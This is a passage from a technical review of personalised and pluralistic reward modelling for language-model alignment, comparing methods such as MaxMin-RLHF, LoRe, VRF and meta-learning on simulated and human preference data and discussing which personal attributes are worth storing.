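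The disagreement in that test came from two sets of instructions, not from people's tastes. On MultiPref, where people really disagreed, Zhang and colleagues found that the version with an average and a spread predicted only 53.3% of choices correctly. When they also used ties and strength of preference, and allowed for people's tendency to give similar responses similar scores, accuracy rose to 66.4%, about the same as the Bradley-Terry model's. The new version was also better at detecting pairs that divided people.

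Comparisons alone don't fix the scale of the predictions, because doubling every average and spread in the formula leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) sets the scale by adding a rough quality score for each response, for example from another reward model. A single average and spread also can't distinguish two opposed camps from a wide range of mild opinions. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) allows predictions with several peaks, and finds that these occur more often where human ratings are more divided.

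### Several reward models that match the split

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward model with a small set. Each member votes for the response it scores higher, and the share of votes should match the share of people:

$$\hat{p}(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(y_1) > r_j(y_2)\big]$$

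Here *αⱼ* is the weight of model *j*, the weights add up to 1, and the bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. In the 55/45 example, a model that ranks A, B, C with a weight of 0.55 and one that ranks B, C, A with a weight of 0.45 together match the votes on all three pairs exactly. The method needs several votes on each pair but no annotator identifiers.

The set can contain fewer models than there are people. If a team could copy the preferences of *k* randomly chosen people, the average squared error in the predicted shares would be at most 1/(4*k*), so 25 models would be enough for a typical error of ten percentage points. In practice, the researchers train one model at a time to reduce the error left by the earlier ones. On four datasets, two to four models matched the votes better than any single model that always sides with one response.

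That baseline is easy to beat. On a pair that splits 66% to 34%, a model that always predicts the majority's choice is off by 34 points, but a single soft-label model could predict the split exactly. The set's advantage is that developers can train a separate assistant on each member, so the answers reflect the different preferences. They can then show users several answers, let them choose an assistant, or pick one at random. Picking at random can give fewer people their favorite response. In the 55/45 example, 50.5% would get it, compared with 55% if everyone got A.

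The members don't necessarily correspond to real groups either. If every pair among three responses splits evenly, half the population might rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, making B everyone's second choice. The halves might instead rank them A, C, B and B, C, A, making C everyone's second choice. Without identifiers, the votes are the same in both cases.

### Putting the worst-off group first

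Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, keep one assistant but train it to help whichever group it currently serves worst. If *r_u* is the reward function of group *u*, the aim is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where *π* is the assistant and the last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The method first has to find the groups. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that best explains their choices, retrains each model on its own annotators, and repeats. This requires identifiers, although the developer trains only one assistant.

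In the 70/30 example, a single assistant that always writes formally matches the formal group's preference 90% of the time and the casual group's only 10% of the time. If we ignore the penalty, the max-min assistant would write formally half the time, so it would match each group's preference 50% of the time. The overall rate would fall from 66% to 50%. The max-min assistant would still write formally half the time if the casual group were 1% of the population.

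Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different tastes, and measured how well one reward model predicted each group's choices:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

The single model was no better than chance for the minority, even when the minority made up a third of the users. The max-min assistant's answers beat the starting model's 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60.0% by the second's. An assistant trained on a ten-to-one mix scored 55.1% and 45.1%. But the max-min training data had equal numbers of users from each group, so the one-to-one mix, which scored 56.0% and 52.0%, is a fairer comparison. With only 50 test prompts, the remaining difference could be due to chance.

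In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, a majority wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. The max-min model wrote reviews that were both positive and short. This is an easy case because the two preferences are compatible, unlike preferences for a formal letter and a casual one.

The method also has to compare rewards between groups. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point, so adding 5 to every reward in one group's model can change which group counts as worst off. A developer therefore has to choose a common scale, and that choice partly determines which groups the method helps.

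### Is one model enough?

Some standards, such as factual accuracy, should be the same for everyone, and combining many people's judgments can help a reward model catch errors. But these shared standards apply to only part of most responses, and a developer can use one model to check facts and others to judge tone.

Safety is another reason to prefer a single model, since a set of reward models might include one that gives high scores to answers most people would reject. But Halpern and colleagues, who developed the calibrated sets, prove that a team can remove the most extreme models with a limited loss of accuracy. A single model also isn't automatically safer. In the jailbreak test, a reward model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful response higher 3.7% of the time, and adding the helpfulness labels raised this to 25.1%. The harmlessness model was useless for judging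 helpfulness, so separate models for the two aims would make more sense than one model that trades them off.

A single model also takes fewer resources to train. *MPO* (2025) criticises MaxMin-RLHF for unstable training and for the resources needed to train several reward models. The objection about resources is weaker for soft labels, which require almost no extra resources once a team has several votes on each pair.

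The main argument against a single model is that no way of combining votes can make one answer suit people who want opposite things. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even methods designed for diverse preferences can reduce several acceptable answers to one target. Sometimes a developer has no alternative to a single model, as with a policy on which requests to refuse, and can only choose the voting rule deliberately and disclose it.

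For most other requests, the assistant could give different people different answers. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to test a method that adapts to users' groups. The best single choice for the worst-served group was worth 1.28 times what Nash learning delivered, but only 1.08 times what the adaptive method did. The gain depends on whether a user's group helps predict their taste. Brodkey and colleagues prove that when it doesn't, no method can guarantee any group more than a shared assistant can.

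## Training a reward model that adapts to each person

The most direct way to serve people with opposite tastes is to train a separate reward model on each person's labels. When Dong and colleagues compared eight methods, separate models came second, but each person in their datasets had thousands of labels. The median Community Alignment annotator gave only 67 labels, which a large model would mostly memorise. Methods for people with few labels therefore learn most of the reward model from everyone's labels and only a small part from each person's.

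### A vector for each person

The personal part is usually a vector, a short list of numbers that represents someone's tastes. The method that did best in Dong and colleagues' comparison gives each annotator a vector and adjusts it during training along with the rest of the model. The model reads the vector together with the prompt and response, so it can score the same letter differently for P-0412, who likes formal letters, and P-0977, who likes casual ones. Training also predicts every label a second time for a generic user *u₀*, who stands for everybody:

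$$L = -\alpha \log P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x, u) \;-\; (1-\alpha)\log P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x, u_0)$$

With *α* at 0 this is the ordinary pooled loss, and with *α* at 1 the model learns only from the personal predictions. The method beat separate models by up to 6%, because each person's vector builds on what the model learned from the others. Putting the annotator's identifier in the prompt as text worked much less well, and extra training data did not improve this approach on a synthetic dataset whose users disagreed about nearly everything.

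A new user has no vector, so the developer can use the generic one, guess one from facts such as age or country, or collect some labels and fit a vector to them. Dong and colleagues also tried giving each new user the reward model of the most similar existing user, but this approach was barely better than using the pooled model.

### Shared reward functions with personal weights

LoRe, a method from 2025, limits what the personal part can express so that fewer labels are enough to learn it. Everyone shares *K* reward functions *φ₁* to *φ_K*, and each person has one weight for each function:

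$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Each shared function is a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding, the internal summary that a pretrained reward model computes for a prompt and response.

Suppose there are two functions, one for formality and one for brevity. P-0412 has weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and P-0977 has the reverse.

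| | Formality | Brevity | Reward for P-0412 | Reward for P-0977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long formal letter | 2 | −1 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| Short casual letter | −1 | 2 | −0.4 | 1.4 |

The gap is 1.8 in each case, so the model predicts that each person picks their preferred letter 86% of the time. For a new user with a formality weight of *w*, the gap between the letters is 3*w* − 3(1 − *w*), or 6*w* − 3. If the user picks the formal letter in three of four such comparisons, the best-fitting gap is ln 3, which makes *w* about 0.68. If the user has made only one comparison and picked the formal letter, the best fit is *w* = 1, and the model predicts that they will pick the formal letter 95% of the time, which is too confident for a single label.

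Some comparisons give no information about *w*. If one letter scores a point higher than the other on both formality and brevity, the gap in their overall scores is 1 whatever the person's weights. A label on that pair can improve the shared functions, but it doesn't help estimate those weights.

LoRe's ban on negative weights also matters. Because LoRe cannot subtract a formality score, it needs a separate function that rewards casual writing to represent someone who dislikes formality. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, compared LoRe with a version that allows negative weights on 60 simulated users. With one shared function, accuracy was 50.9% for LoRe and 89.0% for the version with negative weights. With two functions, LoRe reached 88.8%, so the ban has little effect on accuracy once there are enough functions.

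### Inferring the weights from a few past choices

LoRe has to fit new weights for each new person. Variational methods instead train an encoder, a second network that reads a few past choices and estimates both the person's tastes and how uncertain the estimate is. In the version by Lee and colleagues, called VRF, the encoder turns each past choice *i* into a location *μᵢ* and a variance *σᵢ²*, and then combines them:

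$$\mu_u = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \sigma_u^2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}$$

On a single scale where positive numbers mean formal, a clear choice might give a location of 1 with a variance of 0.5, and a vaguer one a location of −0.5 with a variance of 1. Combining them gives a location of 0.5 and a variance of 0.33. The clear choice counts twice as much, and the uncertainty falls with each choice. Every shared reward function also has its own location and variance, and VRF gives more weight to the functions closest to the person.

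VRF also makes cautious predictions when a person's weighted functions favour different responses. For P-0412, formality favours the formal letter by 3 and brevity favours the casual one by 3. The weighted average is 1.8, but VRF shrinks it to about 1.0, which lowers the predicted probability from 86% to 73%. This shrinkage helps when the weights are uncertain, but it is less suitable for someone who firmly cares about both qualities, because VRF treats that as uncertainty too. On PRISM, the typical difference between predicted probabilities and actual choice rates fell from 8.4 percentage points with a pooled model to 2.7 with VRF.

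Another way to compensate for scarce labels is to learn from people who judged the same responses. *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) links users to the responses they chose or rejected and passes information along the links, much as a shop recommends products that similar customers bought. It represents a new user by averaging the vectors of existing users whose predicted choices match the new user's. The method depends on users having judged some of the same responses. In the main test, 10,000 simulated users each labeled 8 or 16 pairs from a common set of 25,993, so each pair had labels from about three users on average in the 8-label case and six in the 16-label case.

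A language model given someone's past choices in its prompt, marked as chosen or rejected, may not learn that person's preferences from them. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) swapped the marks so that the examples showed the opposite tastes, and the models still kept 86% of their originally correct predictions. The models did use the examples, which raised accuracy on the training data from about 50% to at least 97% in one dataset, but they probably relied on other clues, such as which questions a person had asked before.

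The reward model in *P-GenRM* first writes a description of the person and a weighted list of criteria for the current request, then scores the responses against that list. Averaging several attempts and adding scores inferred from similar users improved its results by about 3%.

### Learning how to adapt

Meta-learning trains a model to adapt well from little data. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, apply it to personal weights on shared reward functions. They divide each person's labels into two parts. Training takes one small step from a common starting point *w₀* using the first part:

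$$w_u = w_0 - \eta\,\nabla L_u(w_0)$$

where *L_u* is the Bradley-Terry loss on that person's labels and *η* is the step size. It then checks the new weights on the second part, and adjusts the starting point and the shared functions so that the next person's step works better.

In the example with two letters, suppose the starting weights are 0.5 and 0.5, the step size is 0.1 and a new user picks the formal letter. One step moves the weights to 0.65 and 0.35, which raises the predicted chance of that choice from 50% to 71%. Fitting the label fully would have raised it to 95%. Taking a single step therefore protects against overconfidence, provided the starting point is good.

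Dong and colleagues found that another meta-learning method, GPO, performed best for new users on one synthetic dataset. With 30 to 300 labels from a person, it performed nearly as well as separate models trained on the full data.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues use test-time training, which changes some of the reward model's own parameters when a person's choices arrive. Let *k⁺* and *k⁻* be the model's internal summaries of a chosen and a rejected response, and *v* a direction that the model associates with high reward. Each past choice changes a matrix *W* inside the model as follows:

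$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\,v\,(k^+ - k^-)^{\top}$$

In a simplified version with one such layer, this raises the score of new responses that resemble the chosen response more than the rejected one. If a new response has a similarity of 0.9 to the chosen response and 0.4 to the rejected one, the change in its score is proportional to +0.5, and reversing the label makes it −0.5. When the researchers repeated their swapping test, 78% of the originally correct predictions changed, compared with 14% for models that only read the choices in the prompt. The developer can drop the past choices from the prompt afterwards, which made scoring about 1.7 to 1.8 times faster.

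### How much personal training adds on human data

The table compares personalised models with pooled ones on choices that people made. Each row uses the same underlying language model for both.

| Data | Method and test | Training labels per person | Pooled | Personalised | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | LoRe, tested by Cai and colleagues | About 3 conversations | 64.4% | 63.0% | −1.4 |
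| PRISM | Meta-learning, Cai and colleagues | About 3 conversations | 64.4% | 64.9% | +0.5 |
| PRISM | VRF, Lee and colleagues | Under 6 conversations | 60.1% | 61.8% | +1.7 |
| Reddit summaries | LoRe, tested by Cai and colleagues | 100 | 67.8% | 68.3% | +0.5 |
| Reddit summaries | Meta-learning, Cai and colleagues | 100 | 67.8% | 68.8% | +1.0 |
| Reddit summaries | Meta-learning, Cai and colleagues | 150 | 68.1% | 69.3% | +1.2 |
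| Reddit summaries | VRF, Lee and colleagues | 150 | 60.9% | 62.9% | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment | Reward Basis Decomposition, Eldagla and colleagues | About 135 pairs | 67.0% | 67.0% | 0.0 |

The best gains amount to one more correct prediction in every 50 to 200 comparisons. Some of that gain may not come from personalisation. Cai and colleagues give extra weight during training to people whose choices the model predicts badly. Without this weighting, their model's accuracy on PRISM was 64.5%, almost the same as the pooled model's. They also report 65.3% with newer embeddings, but the pooled model in their comparison did not use them.

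Reward Basis Decomposition, the method that Eldagla and colleagues propose, measures the personal part directly. It writes each person's weights as a population part plus a personal part:

$$w_u = \bar{w} + \delta_u$$

After training, the researchers set every *δ_u* to zero and tested the model again. Accuracy on Community Alignment changed by less than 0.1 points, so the personal parts added almost nothing. The result was the same when they removed the penalty that keeps *δ_u* small, and when they looked only at annotators with at least 250 pairs. The population part alone beat the pretrained reward model by 3 points.

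They also froze the population part and fitted *δ_u* for 60 new annotators. Fitting on five pairs from each person lowered accuracy from 66.6% to 65.4%, and fitting on 50 pairs lowered it to 66.1%. On PRISM, a person's own weights predicted their choices no better than another randomly chosen person's weights did.

Eldagla and colleagues then tested whether their method could find personal preferences they knew were present. They altered the PRISM embeddings so that two groups of users had opposite preferences along one direction. With 15 pairs per person, personal weights predicted 88% of choices, compared with 57% for a single set of weights. So 15 pairs can be enough to learn a strong, simple difference in taste. But the researchers had built this difference into the embeddings, which ensured that the model could detect it. Real tastes may depend on features that the pretrained embeddings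 barely record, which is plausible because the model that produced them learned to predict pooled preferences.

Other explanations for the small gains are that many people may want much the same thing from most responses, and that noisy labels hide some of the differences between them. Dong and colleagues describe the room for personalisation as the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and the rate at which people agree with themselves. If people's labels match their own preferences 80% of the time, as in the earlier illustration, a pooled model with 67% accuracy leaves a gap of 13 points. Some of that gap will come from the model's mistakes about preferences that everyone shares, so personal training could not close it completely.

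LoRe's original results look much better than these, but a fault in its published code affected them. According to Eldagla and colleagues, who corresponded with LoRe's developers, the code stored each chosen response as ordinary text and each rejected one as a list with brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the chosen response from the punctuation. Correcting the format cut accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model.

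### Why simulated users make the gains look larger

Large human datasets with many labels per person are rare, so many studies simulate the users. UF-P starts from an existing collection of AI responses with separate ratings for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. In the version with two kinds of user, one always prefers the more helpful response and the other the more honest one. In the version with four kinds, each kind chooses by a different one of the four ratings. PersonalLLM scores responses with ten pretrained reward models and creates each simulated user by combining the scores with random weights.

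Several methods have results on both simulated and human data:

| Method | Simulated users | Gain in points | Human data | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-learning | UF-P, two kinds of user | +19.7 | PRISM | +0.5 |
| VRF | PersonalLLM, most varied users | +4.9 | PRISM | +1.7 |
| Reward Basis Decomposition | 60 invented personas | +38.9 | Community Alignment | 0.0 |

The results for test-time training come only from simulated users. Wang, Zhao and colleagues report that, with the smaller of two language models, it beat the pooled model by 25.5 points on UF-P with two kinds of user, 5.7 points on UF-P with four kinds, and 12.4 points on PersonalLLM.

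These users are easier to learn than people because they never misread a response or change their minds. When there are only two kinds of user, the model just has to work out which kind someone is, and one informative choice can be enough. PersonalLLM also suits LoRe and VRF unusually well, because its users are weighted mixtures of shared reward functions, which is the form both methods assume. Success on PersonalLLM shows that a method can recover such weights, but not that people's preferences have this form.

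The choice of test pairs also affects how much personalisation appears to help. The pooled model predicted 90.4% of choices correctly in Lee and colleagues' most varied version of PersonalLLM, but 48.8% in Wang, Zhao and colleagues' version. An accuracy near 50% suggests that the test contained mainly pairs on which the simulated users were about evenly split, which leaves a personalised model far more room to improve. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the gain from personalisation fell from 4.9 to 1.9 points when the simulated users were more alike.

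*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses real people's questions, each with a list of what the person wanted from the answer. A language model wrote one response that followed the list and another that deliberately avoided it. At best, a reward model picked the response that followed the list 75.9% of the time, while models trained for personalisation scored between 49% and 68%.

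The benchmark only partly tests personalisation, since the best model had no information about the user. It could do well without this information because people's wishes overlap with ordinary standards of a good answer. Human checkers also rated the chosen responses somewhat higher for general helpfulness, at 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5, compared with 4.3 to 4.6 for the rejected ones. The benchmark has only one question per person, so it cannot show whether a model learns from someone's earlier choices.

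### People with uncommon tastes

Average accuracy can hide failures for a minority of users. In Dong and colleagues' study, the method with a learned vector had the best average accuracy, but unlike a separate reward model, it only partly learned the preferences of the simulated user who usually disagreed with the majority. The learned-vector method shares most of its parameters across users, so the other seven users still influence its predictions for that user.

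*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on two datasets. In its version of PersonalLLM, the minority is the 15% of simulated users whose preferences have the least support from others. In the other dataset, DSP, three rare preference types each belong to 5% of users, and two common types belong to 25% and 60%.

| Method | PersonalLLM minority | PersonalLLM majority | DSP minority | DSP majority |
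|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| VPL, an earlier variational method | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| Learned vector per person | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Extra weight on minority labels | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

GPO adapted well to new users in Dong and colleagues' test, but it did worse than the pooled model for the minority of users in PersonalLLM. This is hard to see from its overall accuracy of 80.6%. A personalised model still learns mainly from the most common preferences, because they supply most of the training signal.

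PAFO trains a specialist reward model for each group of users, then trains a single model to reproduce each specialist's score gaps on that group's comparisons. The developer needs to know the groups during training but not when the model is in use. A minority specialist reached 86.7% accuracy on PersonalLLM's minority but cut majority accuracy to 74.5%, so PAFO gives up part of the minority's possible gain to avoid harming the majority. Zhao and colleagues constructed the user groups in both datasets, and a developer with real users would first have to find groups that are much less distinct.

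On PRISM, Cai and colleagues report the average accuracy for the tenth of users whom each model predicts worst. Their own method scores 37.9% on this measure, well below chance, but much of this could be luck. If the model were right 65% of the time for every user and each user had 15 independent test pairs, the lowest tenth would average about 43%. Giving extra weight to users who are hard to predict raised the method's score by less than a percentage point.

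### The cost to safety

Training a reward model on one person's choices can also weaken abilities that every user needs. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already judged safety and reasoning well, and trained it further on individual users' labels. Its accuracy on the safety and reasoning parts of RewardBench fell by as much as 20% after training on two synthetic datasets, but hardly changed after training on Reddit summaries, where annotators mostly agreed.

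The synthetic labels may explain part of the loss. The users in one of the datasets differ only in the expertise, level of detail and style they want, so their choices carry no information about safety. A model trained on such narrow data can lose earlier abilities. Methods that leave the main model fixed and change only a few weights should be less prone to this, but the safety test covered only separate models for each person.

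A personal reward model can also learn an unsafe preference accurately. If someone always picks the answer without a warning about a dangerous drug dose, better personalisation makes the model favour such answers more strongly. A developer can avoid this by using a shared model to rule out unsafe or false responses before the personal model chooses among the rest.

### What these methods require of the data

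Each person needs to provide enough labels both to fit the personal part of the model and to test it. If a personalised model and a pooled model disagree on 10% of comparisons, and personalising really improves accuracy by one percentage point, the team needs about 4,000 independent test comparisons across all users before that gain is twice its standard error. For one person, the standard error of measured accuracy is about 11 percentage points with 20 test labels and 5 with 100. A team that wants to know which users its model predicts poorly therefore needs at least 100 test labels each from some users, including users with uncommon tastes.

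The comparisons have to make people trade one quality against another. Drafts written together should do this more often than drafts written independently. Methods that use data from similar users also need several people to judge the same responses, and estimating how much personalisation could help requires repeated judgments from the same person.

A team should put all comparisons from one conversation in either the training set or the test set. Where people share prompts, it should hold out whole prompts as well. Otherwise a model can memorize which response won. Chosen and rejected responses also need identical formatting, as the fault in LoRe's code shows.

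Three quick tests can then show whether the personal part of the model has any effect: setting it to zero, replacing it with another person's, and reversing the labels the model learned it from. If accuracy barely changes, the developer has no reason to keep a personal profile, even one small enough to stay on the user's device.

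## Deciding which personal attributes to store

A team can test each personal attribute the same way it tests the personal part of a reward model, by training with and without the attribute and comparing how well the model predicts people's choices. If the attribute doesn't improve the predictions, the team needs another reason to keep it.

PRISM stored most of the personal attributes a team might consider. Its survey asked for age, gender, employment, marital status, education, ethnicity, religion, English proficiency, and countries of birth and residence, always with a "Prefer not to say" option. Participants also scored how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and safety, described their values, and wrote instructions for an ideal assistant. One participant, whose profile appears in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, asked for "a loyal Canadian friend"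 who gives honest feedback. That phrase may reveal the participant's nationality, which the question didn't ask about.

### An identifier compared with demographics

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled test on five datasets in which 2,614 people had judged 21,632 texts. Depending on the dataset, people rated how intimate, offensive, polite or positive a text was, or whether a conversation with a chatbot was safe. The researchers trained a Llama model, built like a reward model, to predict each person's label. Its input was the text, either alone or with the person's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identifier for the person, or both.

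The first test used new texts and people whose other labels were in the training data. Demographics improved the predictions a little, and the identifier improved them much more. Adding demographics to the identifier made no difference. For people with no labels in the training data, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone. Demographics ought to be most useful in this case, because a team knows nothing else about a new user.

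Orlikowski and colleagues then looked at why demographics had helped with annotators the model had seen in training. The gains were largest for annotators with a unique combination of attributes, and there was no consistent gain for those with a common combination. The model learned little from demographics about how groups differ, but it could use a unique combination to identify an individual. In the politeness data, for example, only one annotator was an Asian woman in her sixties with a college degree.

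These results may not carry over fully to comparisons between responses. Some people find most texts offensive and others almost none, and a model can learn this tendency from an identifier for each person. But a tendency that lowers the scores of two responses equally doesn't affect which one the person chooses. This may partly explain why Eldagla and colleagues found that personal weights added almost nothing on PRISM and Community Alignment.

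The evidence on identifiers is also mixed. Orlikowski and colleagues studied only annotators in the United States, and they cite a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein that found the opposite. In that study, demographics improved predictions, while identifiers made them worse than using the text alone. A team still needs identifiers to compare a person's repeated choices and to keep that person's labels together when splitting the data.

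### How much demographics explain

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured how much of the variation in people's ratings depends on who they are. They fitted a regression to each of ten sets of ratings, with a separate baseline for each text, and found that facts about the annotators explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation.

| What people judged or chose | Facts about them | Share of all variation explained | Share of disagreement about the same text explained |
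|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential candidate | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 71.9% | (no text) |
| Toxicity of online posts | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 10.6% | 14% |
| Social acceptability of actions | Demographics | 9.7% | 15% |
| Irony | Demographics | 9.1% | 11% |
| Sentiment | Demographics, attitudes | 3.6% | 5% |
| Offensiveness | Demographics | 2.9% | 4% |
| Politeness | Demographics | 1.4% | 2.5% |

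The last column, calculated from the paper's results, excludes the differences between texts and gives the share of the remaining variation that the facts explain. This is more relevant to a reward model, which already takes the text as input. The shares are somewhat larger, but at least 85% of the disagreement remains unexplained. Some of it is noise that no stored fact could predict, since people often contradict their own earlier labels.

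The election result shows that facts about people can be highly predictive when they bear directly on the question. The regression included political attitudes and behaviour, so demographics alone would probably have explained less. Hu and Collier advise researchers to have a clear aim when collecting personal information, and to consider asking targeted questions about attitudes, beliefs and behaviour. For a reward model, asking how formal someone likes their letters is probably more useful than asking their age.

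Personal facts aren't much more useful for prediction when they are put in a language model's prompt. Across six models, adding them reduced the average error in predicting toxicity ratings by 0.22 points on a five-point scale, but most of the improvement came from the weaker models. GPT-4, the strongest, did slightly worse with the facts on three of four datasets and better only on irony. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun et al., 2025) likewise found no consistent benefit, and for some groups such prompts made a model's judgments worse.

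### What PRISM shows about topics

In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening prompts of conversations with AI systems into 22 topics. They tested whether age, gender, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted which topic someone chose, after controlling for the type of conversation. Of the coefficients they tested, 11% were significant at the 1% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance, so identity influences what people ask. For example, Black participants discussed climate change less than white participants did, and people born in the United States asked about abortion more than people born in any other region.

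However, most of the possible links between identity and topic did not appear. The researchers also found that in 84% of small clusters of similar prompts, the people who wrote the prompts were at least as demographically mixed as a random sample would be.

Predicting the topic is of little use to a reward model, because its input already includes the prompt. The model has to predict which answer the person will prefer, and people in PRISM who asked the same question still differed in which answers they preferred.

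### Stated preferences and self-written profiles

PRISM participants stated their preferences by scoring the importance of qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety from 0 to 100. After each conversation, they rated the response they had liked best on the same qualities and scored how much each quality had mattered to their choice. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the survey scores and these later ratings.

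One reason may be that people gave similar answers in the survey. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness had average scores between 86 and 89, with most people close to the average, so these scores do little to distinguish one person from another. Scores varied much more on whether an assistant should reflect the user's own values, with an average of 54. The conversation also matters, because someone who gives safety a score of 100 may then ask for a soup recipe, where safety hardly affects their choice of response.

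Self-written instructions can cover preferences that a fixed list misses, and they seem to stay accurate over time. For *PRISM-X*, 530 of the original participants returned after two years to read the instructions they had written in 2023, and 92% agreed that the text still reflected their preferences. Showing people their own words probably encourages them to agree, but fewer than half made any edits, and the edits were small on average.

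The same participants then talked to four models without knowing which was which and rated them from 0 to 100. One model's prompt included personal information, and each participant was randomly assigned one version of that prompt. This model averaged 52 when the prompt included only demographics, and 59 when it also included a summary of the person's stated preferences and past conversations, about the same as a generic model. A model fine-tuned on everyone's ratings, with a small personal component for each participant, averaged 65, but only 1.5 points of its lead came from the personal component.

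This is weak evidence that using demographics does harm. The models with personal prompts wrote the shortest responses, and participants tended to choose longer ones. Once the researchers adjusted for length, the disadvantage of personal prompts largely disappeared. They also used fairly small models and did not optimise the prompts. Still, the result shows that adding a profile to a model's prompt may not improve its answers.

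*PRISM-X* also gave GPT-4o each participant's demographics, instructions and description of their values, and asked it to rank the four models from that person's conversations. It picked the person's favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time. Some of GPT-4o's success probably came from knowing what most people like, such as specific answers, so the profile itself may have contributed little.

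Simulated users can make both profiles and personalised training look more useful than they are with real people, because simulated users' preferences come from the profile. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) warns similarly about benchmarks without real people. In *PRISM-X*, an automated grader scored how much users repeated details from their profiles, on a scale from 1 to 10. Simulated users averaged 3.6 and people averaged 1.4.

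### Past choices and shorter substitutes for them

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, compared several kinds of stored information directly. They trained a model to predict ratings with no information about the person, with demographics, with some of the person's past ratings, or with a short description of their values. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote each description from the same past ratings. They measured the value of stored information *s* by how much it improved the log probability of the rating *y* that a person gave to an item *x*:

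$$I(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y \mid x, s)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y \mid x)\big]$$

Suppose the model gives someone's actual rating a probability of 50% with no information about them, 70% with their past ratings and 65% with the description. The past ratings then raise the log probability by ln(0.70/0.50), or about 0.34, and the description raises it by ln(0.65/0.50), or about 0.26. The description therefore keeps about 78% of the useful information in the past ratings.

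On the four largest datasets, past ratings were generally the most useful, and the descriptions preserved more than 70% of their value. Demographics usually added little and did better than the descriptions only on a survey of American opinion, where political affiliation was a strong predictor. The comparison is less certain for AI assistants, because the large datasets covered opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgments. PRISM was the only dataset of chat preferences, and its results were too noisy to rank the options with confidence.

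A team could store even less by assigning users to groups. Sorensen and colleagues sorted people into a few groups, each with one shared description. Two groups preserved 60% of the useful information on a dataset of chatbot safety ratings and 51% on the opinion survey, and eight groups did about as well there as individual descriptions. On the datasets of hate speech and moral judgments, the groups preserved much less, though still at least 20%. Where a few groups work well, a developer could keep only a group number from one to eight for each user and delete the ratings used to assign it. The developer could then no longer retrain on that user's labels or notice that their tastes had changed.

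Annotators' written explanations need more careful handling than their choices. Chen and colleagues found that even simple features of an explanation, such as its length and the kinds of words in it, help to identify its writer.

### Memories taken from a person's chats

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, published in October 2026, tested whether people prefer responses that use facts an assistant remembers from earlier conversations. The 87 participants first ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT accounts. It produced a profile with broad facts (such as age range and occupation), likely preferences (in areas such as food, work and travel) and recent queries. Participants could edit the profile before submitting it, and they added events from the past month.

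For each query, the researchers' software retrieved nine of the participant's memories. A model picked at random from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 then wrote one response with the memories and one without. The researchers instructed the model to use memories either only if they would meaningfully improve the answer (conservative), where relevant (ordinary), or whenever possible (aggressive). Participants saw the responses side by side, labelled only A and B, and chose the one they would rather receive.

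| Condition | Preferred response with memories | Preferred response without memories | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative instructions | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary instructions | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Aggressive instructions | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.2, ordinary | 44.1% | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary | 30.7% | 59.5% | 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, ordinary | 48.1% | 36.5% | 15.4% |

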